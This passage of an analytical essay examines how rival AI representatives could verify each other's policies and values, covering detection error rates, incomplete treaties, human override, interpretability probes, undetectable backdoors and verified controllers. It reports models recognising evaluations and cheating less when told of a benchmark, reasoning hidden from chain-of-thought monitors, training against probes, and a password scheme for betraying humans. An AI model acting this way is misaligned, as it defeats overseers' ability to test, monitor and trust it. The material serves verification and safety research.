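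The rival therefore cooperates with probability 1 − *f* if the representative is honest and 1 − *q* if it switches. As before, these probabilities must differ by at least 1/3, so honesty pays when

*q* − *f* ≥ 1/3.

(At exactly 1/3, the two choices pay the same.)

| Switches caught (*q*) | False alarms (*f*) | Payoff from honesty (2 − 3*f*) | Payoff from switching (3 − 3*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
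| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A rival can deter betrayal even if it misses most betrayals, as long as it rarely accuses an honest program. A rival that catches 90 percent of betrayals does not deter betrayal if it also accuses 60 percent of honest programs. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses a version of this idea without false alarms to explain why people cooperate in experiments. It assumes they expect others to notice a planned betrayal some of the time.

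The rival also needs a reason to cooperate, so the representative must inspect it too. If both programs defect when they raise an alarm, and their error rates are the same, honesty is the better choice when *q* ≥ 1/3 + 2*f*/3. This condition is slightly easier to satisfy, because an honest program that raises a false alarm at least keeps what it would have given up by cooperating. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) does the same calculation for a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs and finds that *q* must be at least 1/5 + 4*f*/5.

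Detection can be less reliable when the players meet repeatedly. If there are no false alarms, detection in Block and Levine's game must succeed 20 percent of the time when the players meet once, 10 percent when they meet twice, and about 0.25 percent when they meet a hundred times. Players can see and punish an early betrayal, so they are mainly tempted to betray in the last round, and even a small risk of losing cooperation in every round outweighs the gain from doing so. A long-lasting border agreement might benefit in the same way, but not if a single raid could destroy one side.

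These calculations assume that each program is bound to act on its alarm. This avoids a problem that *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) identifies when the observer is free to choose its response. In Bagwell's model, one player commits to an action, and the other observes it with slight noise before acting. If the second player is certain that the first will keep its commitment, it attributes any surprising observation to noise and ignores it. The first player can then break the commitment without consequence, so it loses the advantage of having committed. A reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, shows that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If players can randomize and the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

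If there are many rivals, not all of them need to inspect the representative. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, prove that it is enough for at least two other players to observe each player's program without error, provided everyone can make public announcements. With only one observer, a cheater could accuse that observer in return, and the remaining players would not know which of the two to punish. With two observers, the cheater faces two accusations, while each observer faces at most one.

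## Whether rivals must verify the AI's alignment or only its policy

Rivals that inspect the representative could verify its policy, its values, or both. The choice matters because nobody knows how to write down human values precisely, and the argument that superintelligences will leave humans out of their deals relies partly on this difficulty. If rivals need to verify only the policy, the representative can join an agreement without proving what it values.

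### The case for checking only the policy

In a program game, the rival's payoff depends only on the two programs, whatever the reasons for choosing them. If an AI devoted to human welfare and an AI devoted to paperclips submit the same binding program, the rival does equally well against either.

Suppose the representative can make a single exchange with the rival, trading fuel the rival needs for metal the representative needs. At noon, each either releases its goods or keeps them, with the same payoffs as in the border game. Both submit bounded FairBot, find the necessary proofs, and release the goods, so each gets 2. The rival's expected payoff is 2 whether it puts the chance that the representative is aligned with humanity at 10 percent or 90 percent, because it gets 2 from an aligned or a misaligned representative.

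The proof is enough here because there are only two actions, both sides can define them exactly, and neither side has anything left to do after noon. The rival still has to confirm that the disclosed program is the one running and that nobody can interrupt it before noon.

Evidence of the AI's alignment couldn't replace proof of its policy. If the rival is going to cooperate anyway, humanity gets 3 if its AI keeps the fuel and 2 if it releases it, so an AI that cared only about human welfare and was free to choose would keep the fuel. A rival that had confirmed only the AI's alignment would therefore have some reason to expect betrayal, unless the humans also cared about keeping their word to rivals.

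### Negotiator programs

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, argues that each party can write a separate program to negotiate for it, so the parties don't have to read each other. The negotiator programs read one another and reach a verdict. A negotiator that is hard to understand is less likely to get a deal, so each party has an incentive to submit one that is easy to reason about and faithfully pursues that party's aims. Even humans, who can't disclose their brains, could take part by disclosing a program.

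Another commenter objected that a superintelligence could send a negotiator that doesn't know its sender's true goals, let it win the largest possible concessions, and break the deal later. The negotiator would pass any test of sincerity because it is sincere, while the superintelligence that sent it could deceive the other side without being inspected.

Nesov replied that every way of negotiating is pointless if the parties won't respect the result, so this is a separate problem from unreadable minds. He added that capable AIs can learn whether others will respect a verdict just as they learn other facts, and that they all have a reason to share the relevant information because they all gain from cooperation.

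He is right that the two problems are separate, but the second still has to be solved. If a party can ignore the verdict without anyone noticing, that alone rules out cooperation in the border game. The rival must therefore verify both the negotiator and whatever makes the representative follow the negotiator's verdict.

One way to do this is to show that the representative always obeys verdicts. The rival then still has to inspect the representative, but only for this one property. Another way is to give the negotiator control of whatever is at stake. If only the negotiator can launch the ships that could cross the border, the representative's intentions matter only if it can take back control or build other ships. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, gives a similar example of a credible commitment: an AI deploys subagents bound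 to instructions that others can audit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest building the AI in modules so that it can reveal the code for its strategy without revealing its private information. This requires the code and the private information to be truly separate. They warn that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and that AIs trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

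### Agreements that leave cases open

The exchange at noon was easy to specify, but most agreements aren't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. An ideal contract would cover every action in every possible situation, but real ones almost never do, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose, to settle once they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

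Even if the policy is a program, which does something in every case, the rival still needs to know that what it does counts as cooperation. "Respect the border" is exact in a payoff table, but its meaning in space is vague. The designers can replace it with "none of our ships crosses this surface", which is easier to verify but covers less. Or they can leave the meaning to the representative's judgment, but then the rival has to verify that judgment.

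Suppose the two sides sign a border agreement for a thousand years, and the rival verifies a proof that the representative will not send ships across the border during that time. In year 300, the representative discovers how to draw gas from a star on the rival's side using equipment on its own side. No ship crosses the border, so the proof is still correct, but the rival loses the star.

Suppose each century has a 10 percent chance of producing such a gap, the representative exploits every gap it finds, and the rival treats any exploited gap as defection from the whole agreement. As before, the rival cooperates only if it is more than one-third confident that this won't happen. The chance of getting through ten centuries without a gap is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, just enough for the rival to cooperate. Over eleven centuries, the chance falls to 31 percent, and the rival defects.

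If the rival has good evidence that the representative would settle nine gaps out of ten fairly, the chance of exploitation falls to 1 percent per century, and the rival would accept an agreement lasting up to 109 centuries. Such evidence made no difference in the exchange at noon, but here it allows an agreement ten times as long.

People fill gaps in their contracts with help from the society around them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because they know that breaking it could lead to a fine, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. The right choice also depends on context. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies,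 perhaps nobody would care about the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI would need to predict what a community will penalize, because a complete list of norms is as impossible to write as a complete contract. A representative and a rival may have no community in common, and no court to settle their disputes. They could fill the gaps in other ways:

- **Require consent.** Neither side does anything the agreement doesn't mention unless the other approves. A rival could verify this rule more easily than good judgment, but it gives each side a veto over harmless or urgent actions. If an approaching object threatened the representative's territory, the rival could charge a high price for permission to deflect it.
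- **Decide in advance who decides.** Economists who study incomplete contracts recommend giving control of an asset to the party whose unwritten choices affect its value most. The rival would know who controls each star near the border, but whoever has control can still use it selfishly.
- **Name an arbiter.** Both sides could inspect a third program and agree to accept its rulings. They would then need to trust the arbiter's judgment instead of each other's.

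Precise rules can also make the remaining gaps more dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only part of the work. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. An AI whose treaty forbids only measurable harms has a similar reason to look for harms that the other side can't measure.

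Even in a long agreement, the rival needs to know how humanity's AI will treat the rival's interests when the text gives no answer. It doesn't need to verify that the AI is aligned with humanity. A perfectly aligned AI might exploit every gap in the text for humanity's benefit, so an AI with no concern for humans but a strong attachment to the agreement's purpose would be a safer partner.

### Successors and rewritten code

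A proof about the representative's program doesn't automatically cover the programs that the representative writes. The representative could follow the rule itself but build another AI that raids the rival. It could also rewrite its own program to remove the rule.

The designers can extend the policy so that each version builds or becomes only programs that it has proved will follow the same rule. If the first version follows this extended policy, so do all the later ones. But Löb's theorem prevents a version from accepting whatever its successor proves, so each version must check that its successor's code follows this particular rule.

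The extended policy will also have gaps. For example, the representative might give money or advice to an AI it didn't build, and the designers would have to decide whether the policy covers that. Values can cover such cases more naturally, because an AI that wants the agreement to succeed has a reason not to undermine it through others, even in ways nobody listed.

A goal may also be simpler to check than everything that follows from it. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this possibility for surrogate goals, which designers add to an AI so that enemies will threaten those goals instead of what the designers really care about. Other parties might worry that an AI with this protection will bargain harder. To rule this out directly, they would have to verify how it would have bargained in situations that never arise. The group asks whether it would be enough to verify the change to the AI's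 goals and that the AI has full control of the bargaining.

Verifying a goal may still be very hard. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks how an AI could prove how much it values peace relative to conflict, even if its goals were written out. For a large AI civilization, the only way to find out might be to run compute-heavy simulations of what that civilization would do.

### Bargaining over the terms

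Two AIs also have to choose an agreement before they can keep it. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure everyone works for the owners' benefit. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

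In a merger, each side's values become part of the terms, so the representative would have to state what humans want in a form the new AI could pursue. Humans would suffer most from a mistake, so they have more reason than the rival to check the statement. The rival would mainly want to know whether the representative had exaggerated its demands to get a larger share.

Values matter in ordinary bargaining too, because they affect how willing each side is to fight. Suppose the representative and its rival dispute a region worth 1. The rival offers the representative a share, and they go to war if the representative refuses. Each side has an even chance of winning the whole region. War lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1. It lowers the representative's payoff by 0.4 if the representative cares a great deal about the people who would die, and by 0.1 otherwise. The representative therefore accepts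 any share of at least 0.1 if it cares that much about the deaths, and any share of at least 0.4 if it doesn't.

If the rival thinks the two cases are equally likely, it expects to do better by offering 0.1 than 0.4. The representative always accepts 0.4, which leaves the rival with 0.6. An offer of 0.1 leaves the rival with 0.9 if the representative accepts and 0.4 if they fight, or 0.65 on average. The rival therefore makes the lower offer, even though this creates a 50% chance of a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

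The representative could prevent the war by proving its values, but this might hurt the humans it serves. The rival would offer only 0.1 if it learned that the representative would suffer greatly from war. Staying silent may not help either. An AI that minded war less would want to prove it, so the rival could take silence as a sign that the representative minds war a lot. Economists call this unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unraveling can fail when disclosure would also expose a weakness. They prove that efficient agreements remain possible if each side can make its disclosures conditional on the other's commitments.

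Alternatively, the representative could bind itself to refuse any share below 0.4. If the rival verifies this policy before making its offer, its best choice is to offer 0.4 and keep 0.6, since war would give it only 0.4. The rival no longer needs to know the representative's values, because the policy determines how the representative will respond.

But this approach fails if the rival simultaneously commits to offering no more than 0.1. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of the same resource before either can see what the other has done. They end up in conflict because both commitments are credible. Clifton suggests that AIs could also commit to a fallback, such as another round of bargaining under different rules, if their first commitments are incompatible.

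### When people can overrule the representative

If people can retrain, overrule or shut down the representative, its present code doesn't determine what it will do later. A rival's proof would show only how the representative behaves if people leave it alone, so the rival would also have to predict what people will do, including future leaders and anyone else who might gain access.

Many proposals for today's AI agents include this kind of human control. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements and commitments with their users, and to check with a user before making any commitment beyond what that user has approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points, with closer oversight of actions that are risky or hard to reverse. These are sensible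 safeguards against a misaligned agent, but a rival gains less from a promise that the representative's users can cancel.

Some interventions are also easier to detect than others. A rival might notice a shutdown, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that for AIs in continual training, the usual intervention is a silent change to the parameters, which is closer to replacing the AI than to overruling it. The rival would have to detect the change and then verify the new version.

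If there is a 2 percent chance each year that people will make the representative break an agreement, and the rival again treats any breach as defection from the whole agreement, the rival will accept a term of up to 54 years. At 5 percent a year, the limit is 21 years. In this case the representative's alignment matters indirectly to the rival, because people have less reason to overrule an AI that does what they want.

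Rivals may not trust people's promises much. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that humans can't credibly promise to honor rights that protect an AI's wellbeing, especially as AIs become more capable. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a workaround for a company that wants to pay a misaligned AI for safe work. The company signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. These people can sue if the company doesn't pay, and they promise to spend the money as the AI asks.

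In the comments on the proposal, its author writes that credibility would come mostly from particular people keeping their promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. Another commenter points out that the AI can't easily tell whether the contracts exist, because the company might be faking what the AI sees. A rival superintelligence outside human control would be harder to fool this way, but it would have little reason to rely on human courts.

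#### Fixed terms

The two sides could make short agreements and renew them after a new inspection. With a 2 percent annual chance of a breach, the rival can be 82 percent confident that a ten-year agreement will last. People remain free to change course at each renewal.

Short terms don't help if a single breach could destroy the rival. They may also fail if the balance of power is shifting, because a rival that expects to be weaker at the next renewal may prefer to fight before then. Clifton notes that a country may attack now if it expects its opponent to become much stronger soon.

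#### Resources beyond recall

The representative could also deposit a bond that people can't take back and that goes to the rival if the representative raids across the border. Against a cooperating rival, a raid raises humanity's payoff from 2 to 3, so losing a bond worth more than 1 makes the raid unprofitable. The bond deters people who weigh the consequences, but someone might still order a raid out of anger or by mistake.

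A raid lowers the rival's payoff from 2 to −1, so a bond of 3 would compensate it fully. The rival would then get 2 whatever people decided, and wouldn't need to predict their decision. But the bond needs a holder that can recognize a raid and that neither side can rob or corrupt. The bond also can't help a rival that doesn't survive the raid, and humans can't use the resources while the bond is held.

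#### Human decision rules in the policy

People could keep some control over the representative and write the limits of that control into the policy. Suppose they can end the agreement with one year's notice, and the representative will refuse any order to raid before the year is up. The rival can then try to prove that the representative will respect the border until then under every possible sequence of human orders. If the proof succeeds, the rival doesn't need to know which orders people will give.

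*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a similar limit for AI agents that work for governments. They would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The proposal builds on *Law-Following AI*, which argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law.

Such rules cover orders that the program receives as inputs, but not changes made from outside, such as retraining or replacing the program. The two sides would therefore also need physical limits on who can alter it. The Singapore Consensus's defined intervention points could help, because the representative could disclose when people may intervene and what they may change.

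The rules must also cover situations where no human is available to approve a change. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would make later conflicts less destructive. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

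People could also reassure a rival by giving up information they would need to intervene. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates the right to decide from the practical ability to do so. A manager who stays uninformed is less likely to overrule an employee, so the employee has more reason to put in effort. If people received few details about the representative's dealings with a rival, they would interfere less, but they would also be less likely to notice if the representative was misaligned.

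### Evidence for humans and evidence for rivals

Humans depend on their AI representative in almost everything it does, including many situations that nobody can list in advance. Like a rival with a very long and incomplete agreement, they therefore need evidence of the representative's values. A rival that wants only a border or a single exchange needs evidence of the representative's conduct on that subject. Proof that the representative respects the border is almost no evidence to humans that it is aligned.

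Evidence of alignment would help a rival predict the representative's conduct if the rival also knew that humans want to keep their promises to parties like itself. A superintelligence could learn a lot about this from human writing. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* argues that people are fairly credible, and that AIs' training data contain hard-to-fake evidence of this. But people have also broken many treaties, often with parties too weak to do anything about it. A rival that expected to stay powerful could put more weight on human promises.

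Conduct can also be evidence of alignment if a misaligned AI would have to give up more to behave the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers can signal their ability with a degree because earning one takes them less effort. They suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input might work the same way, because a misaligned AI loses more when people replace its choice with theirs. People would have to look at which decisions the AI brings to them, not just how many, since a misaligned AI could ask about harmless decisions and keep quiet about the ones that matter.

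When the representative lets people change its decisions more readily, they have more reason to believe it is aligned, but a rival can rely less on its promises. The designers could address this conflict by having the representative follow human corrections on everything except the specific matters it has promised to a rival. The rival would verify those exceptions, and people would judge the representative's behavior on everything else. But people would need strong evidence of alignment before a promise took effect, because afterwards they could no longer correct the representative on the matters it covered.

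## Showing that a neural network follows the stated policy

The proofs about FairBot work because its rule is written in its code. A modern AI's code only specifies arithmetic, which combines an input with a huge table of learned numbers (the weights) and repeats this through many layers. Depending on the weights, the same code can run an AI that respects the border or one that raids across it, so a rival that receives only the code learns almost nothing about the representative's conduct. If the rival also receives the weights, it has a complete description, but even a small language model has eight billion weights, and a person reading one per second would need about 250 years to finish.

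If the rival knows the exact input, including any random numbers the network uses, it can run the network and see the output without understanding the weights. The record of that run is a proof of what the network does on that input. But the representative's decisions will depend on messages, sensor readings and its own earlier reasoning, which nobody can list in advance, so the rival also needs evidence about inputs it hasn't tried.

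### Behavioral tests

If the rival tests the representative in a million randomly chosen situations and it cooperates in all of them, the rival can be 95 percent confident that the representative would defect in fewer than about three in a million situations of the same kind. But these tests are poor evidence about rarer defections. If the representative defects on only one input in a trillion, a million tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of catching a defection.

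The real decision may also differ from every test in ways the AI can notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

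An AI can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. If it suspects a test equally often in tests and in real negotiations, it can't use its suspicion to pick the right moment to betray. But suppose it suspects a test in 96 percent of tests and half of real negotiations, and defects only when it doesn't suspect one. It would then defect in 4 percent of the tests and 50 percent of the negotiations.

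Some models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small and peralice calls it tentative, but a rival that tested Fable 5.2 only with the line included would have underestimated how often it cheats without the line by a factor of about five.

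According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A rival could also read the representative's written reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although doing so over tens of thousands of words is still difficult for them.

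A superintelligent rival could build far more convincing tests than people can. But the representative is about as capable as the rival, and it needs only one overlooked clue to recognize a test. The rival also cannot try every input, however skilled it is.

### Predicting behavior from a network's internals

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn how the network works, and can train a small model, called a probe, to predict something from them. If a probe could predict betrayal, a rival could use it to look for signs of betrayal in advance.

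Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tried to predict choices such as whether a model would refuse a request or follow an instruction that someone had slipped into its data. They used four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, all of which reason in writing before answering. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the model respond to a prompt, and split the response into sentences.
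2. Restart the model ten times from the end of each sentence, and count how often it goes on to show the behavior.
3. Train a probe to predict this frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence.
4. Test the probe on new prompts.

The probes identified the more likely behavior 64 to 91 percent of the time, and exceeded 70 percent in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task. The border game requires two-thirds accuracy. In a rough comparison, the weakest probe falls just short of that and the best one is well above it.

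Recognizing a behavior after the fact turned out to be different from predicting it. Probes trained only on the model's final answers were much worse at forecasting. A rival therefore couldn't just study records of past betrayals and look for the same pattern in the representative.

Often the model also hadn't settled on a choice before it started reasoning. When a model responded to each prompt ten times, its responses disagreed with one another on 23 to 88 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and task. In one example, a model had a 70 percent chance of complying with a request after it began its response with "Okay, so I need to", but only a 40 percent chance after "Alright, so I need to". A rival would therefore have to keep monitoring the representative while it reasoned.

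*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the activations of a model's answer earlier, before the model has produced the first word. The forecasts carry over to new kinds of prompts and contain information about how the model will behave. But they cover only one layer in each of two models and apply only to particular text-generation settings. A rival that relied on such a forecast would also have to verify that the representative kept those settings.

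Interpretability can also help testers deal with a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals during its audits and linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A rival would need to know both the size and the direction of the effect to correct its test results.

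The people who built these networks weren't trying to fool the probe. But the representative's designers could train it against a known probe until the probe predicted cooperation every time. The rival could keep its probe secret, but its decision would then depend on something the representative couldn't see, so the representative would have less reason to cooperate.

Greater ability should help a rival more in reading the network's weights than in testing the network, because a rival with the weights already has all the information and only has to understand it. It might understand the representative's network as well as a programmer understands a short program. But nobody knows how much of a large network can be understood this way.

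### Proofs about a whole network

A probe's prediction is always a statistical guess. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves guarantees about small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network's task was to pick the largest number from a short list.

The most obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. For a language model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs.

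A compact proof saves work by using an explanation of how the network operates. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A better explanation gives a higher minimum and a shorter proof. The minimum is correct even if the explanation is poor and comes from the representative.

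Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is compounding structureless errors. An explanation of part of a network is usually approximate, and what it leaves out may have no pattern. The proof must assume that each omitted part causes the largest error it could. For example, suppose 100 omitted parts can each shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a shift of 1. In a network with billions of weights, this allowance can easily become so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

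The rival also needs a proof that the representative respects the border on every input where a raid is possible. A guarantee about average accuracy is not enough for a treaty, because even if the representative provably respects the border in at least 99.9 percent of situations, the real decision could be one of the exceptions.

The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit that studies how to predict AI behavior from a model's internals. Its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a simple type of network without running it on any samples, and the method is more efficient than sampling. Such a method could in principle estimate the chance of a betrayal too rare to show up in tests. But it doesn't guarantee that its estimate is right, and it applies to networks with random weights,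 before any training. The representative's network would be trained, and a deliberate exception to the stated policy is the kind of structure that random weights don't have.

A superintelligence could find explanations that people would miss. But if part of a network has no pattern, no explanation can shorten the proof for that part. The representative's designers could help by choosing an easily explained network from many that perform equally well.

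### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Cryptography gives reason to doubt that careful inspection of a network's complete weights would eventually reveal every hidden exception. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with a secret key change a network's output by slightly changing its input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) were the first to prove that a network's maker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find.

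In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that decides on loans. The network does well in the bank's tests, but the company can tell any customer how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan. Similarly, a particular flicker in a sensor reading might switch the representative from respecting the border to raiding.

One of their constructions works on any network. The maker adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the network gives whatever output the maker chose. An inspector who can only send inputs to the network would have to forge a signature to trigger this even once. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that anyone who has the weights can easily spot the signature check.

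The other construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks that start from a layer of random numbers. The maker follows the agreed training procedure exactly but cheats when drawing these numbers. In one version, they vary slightly more along a secret direction, so shifting an input in that direction can change the network's answer. To distinguish these numbers from honestly drawn ones, an inspector who doesn't know the direction would have to solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

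An inspection that can't tell a network with a backdoor from one without raises an alarm about equally often for both. The rate of caught betrayals minus the rate of false alarms, *q* − *f*, is therefore about 0, while deterring betrayal in the border game requires at least 1/3. If the maker can always plant such a backdoor, it can deviate from the stated policy without being detected, which rules out cooperation.

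The proof assumes that the inspector has limited computing time and that the underlying problems are hard, and it covers only networks much simpler than a language model. Eggen and colleagues planted similar backdoors in modern image classifiers, and none of the five defenses they tried could disable them without making the network unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that these backdoors are undetectable. They also describe earlier backdoors for language models that no efficient inspector can trigger, although the inspector may be able to tell that something is there. Detecting that would be enough for a rival, which can refuse to cooperate with any network that contains a part it can't explain.

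#### Readers with unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some networks, even unlimited computing power would not reliably reveal tampering. The result therefore holds even against a superintelligent rival that might solve problems thought to be hard. These networks begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and their later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. The maker draws the random numbers together with a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to any input leaves the output almost the same. The maker of a network that watches the border could use the pattern to hide a change in what the network sees.

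Honest and tampered networks come from almost the same probability distribution. If the layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the distance between the two distributions is √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If this distance is 0.01, *q* − *f* is at most 0.01 for every possible inspection.

A rival with unlimited computing power could still find the pattern by trying all the possibilities. But honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which are too hard to find with ordinary computing power. A rival that found such a pair would know that the network could fail in this way, but not whether its maker knew. For a treaty, knowing about the weakness may matter more than knowing who was responsible. This kind of backdoor is also narrow, because it makes different inputs produce nearly identical outputs without letting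 the maker choose those outputs.

#### Soares's password

Soares describes how an AI with control over its own mind could hide something from humans but not from another superintelligence. The AI adds a few parts that are too complicated for humans to follow, one of which contains a password, such as "potato". The other superintelligence reads the AI's mind, finds the password, and repeats it to show that it has understood everything. The AI then cooperates with the other superintelligence and betrays the humans, who understood most of its mind and thought that was enough.

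The password only requires some readers to be better than others, not a problem that is hard for everyone. A representative as able as its rivals could find a password meant to exclude humans. But a slightly more able rival could set a harder one, and the representative would have no way to know what it had missed. Its safest response, like FairBot's, is to defect against any mind it can't read completely.

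### Removing what inspection can't find

It may be possible to disable a backdoor that nobody can find, and Goldwasser, Kim and their coauthors considered a few ways to do so. A little extra training might disrupt a backdoor, but one based on digital signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can stop the trigger from working if the defender knows how large the trigger is. However, a maker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

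Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to remove some backdoors without looking for them. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers to 15 percent of questions. Take *n* to be 100, so that only the last two digits count, and suppose you want to know 20 + 30:

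1. Pick a random number, such as 47.
2. Ask the program for 20 + 47, which is 67, and for 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100.
3. Ask it for 67 + 83, which is 50 modulo 100. The random number has canceled out.
4. Repeat with other random numbers, and take the most common answer.

Corrupting the program's answer to 20 + 30 would achieve nothing, because this method almost never uses that answer. The researchers extended the idea to networks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as linear or polynomial formulas. A judgment about whether to trust a particular rival has no known structure of this kind, so the representative couldn't reconstruct the answer from its answers to random other questions.

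The two sides could also prevent tampering during training. The backdoors that survive full disclosure in the 2022 paper, and those of Bogdanov and colleagues, require the maker to control the random numbers used in training. The rival could supply these numbers, or the two sides could generate them together. The maker would then have to prove that it had followed the agreed training procedure, and proving this takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof would show that nobody had planted one of these backdoors, but not which policy the network had learned.

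Attackers leave more evidence when they can install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko (2026) studied such attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The network has to learn from these labels which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor.

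This gives a rival little reassurance about the representative, because its makers set the weights and the random numbers. It is more useful to the humans if they suspect that a rival slipped bad data into their AI's training. They would first need to get examples of the trigger, which can be the hardest part.

If a rival insists on training the network further or retraining it from scratch, the humans it serves also have to establish again that the result is aligned with them.

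### Giving a verified program the power to act

The designers can avoid most of these difficulties by not letting the network act directly. The network would make proposals, and a small program called a controller would check each one against fixed rules and carry out only those that pass. The controller limits what the larger AI can do, whereas a negotiator program bargains on the larger AI's behalf.

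Suppose only the controller can steer the representative's ships. The network proposes courses, and the controller rejects any that it calculates would cross the border. The designers then prove that the controller never sends a ship across, whatever the network proposes. The proof holds even for proposals produced by a backdoor or a hidden part of the network, so the rival doesn't need to search the network for either.

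The decision to cooperate can work in a similar way. The controller runs bounded FairBot, and the network suggests proofs that the rival will cooperate. The controller tries these suggestions first, then searches through the remaining proofs. For this it needs only a short proof checker, like the one Duclaux and colleagues relied on. A bad network can only slow the search down. With a deadline, however, a long enough delay has the same effect as defecting, so the controller should also accept suggestions from the rival.

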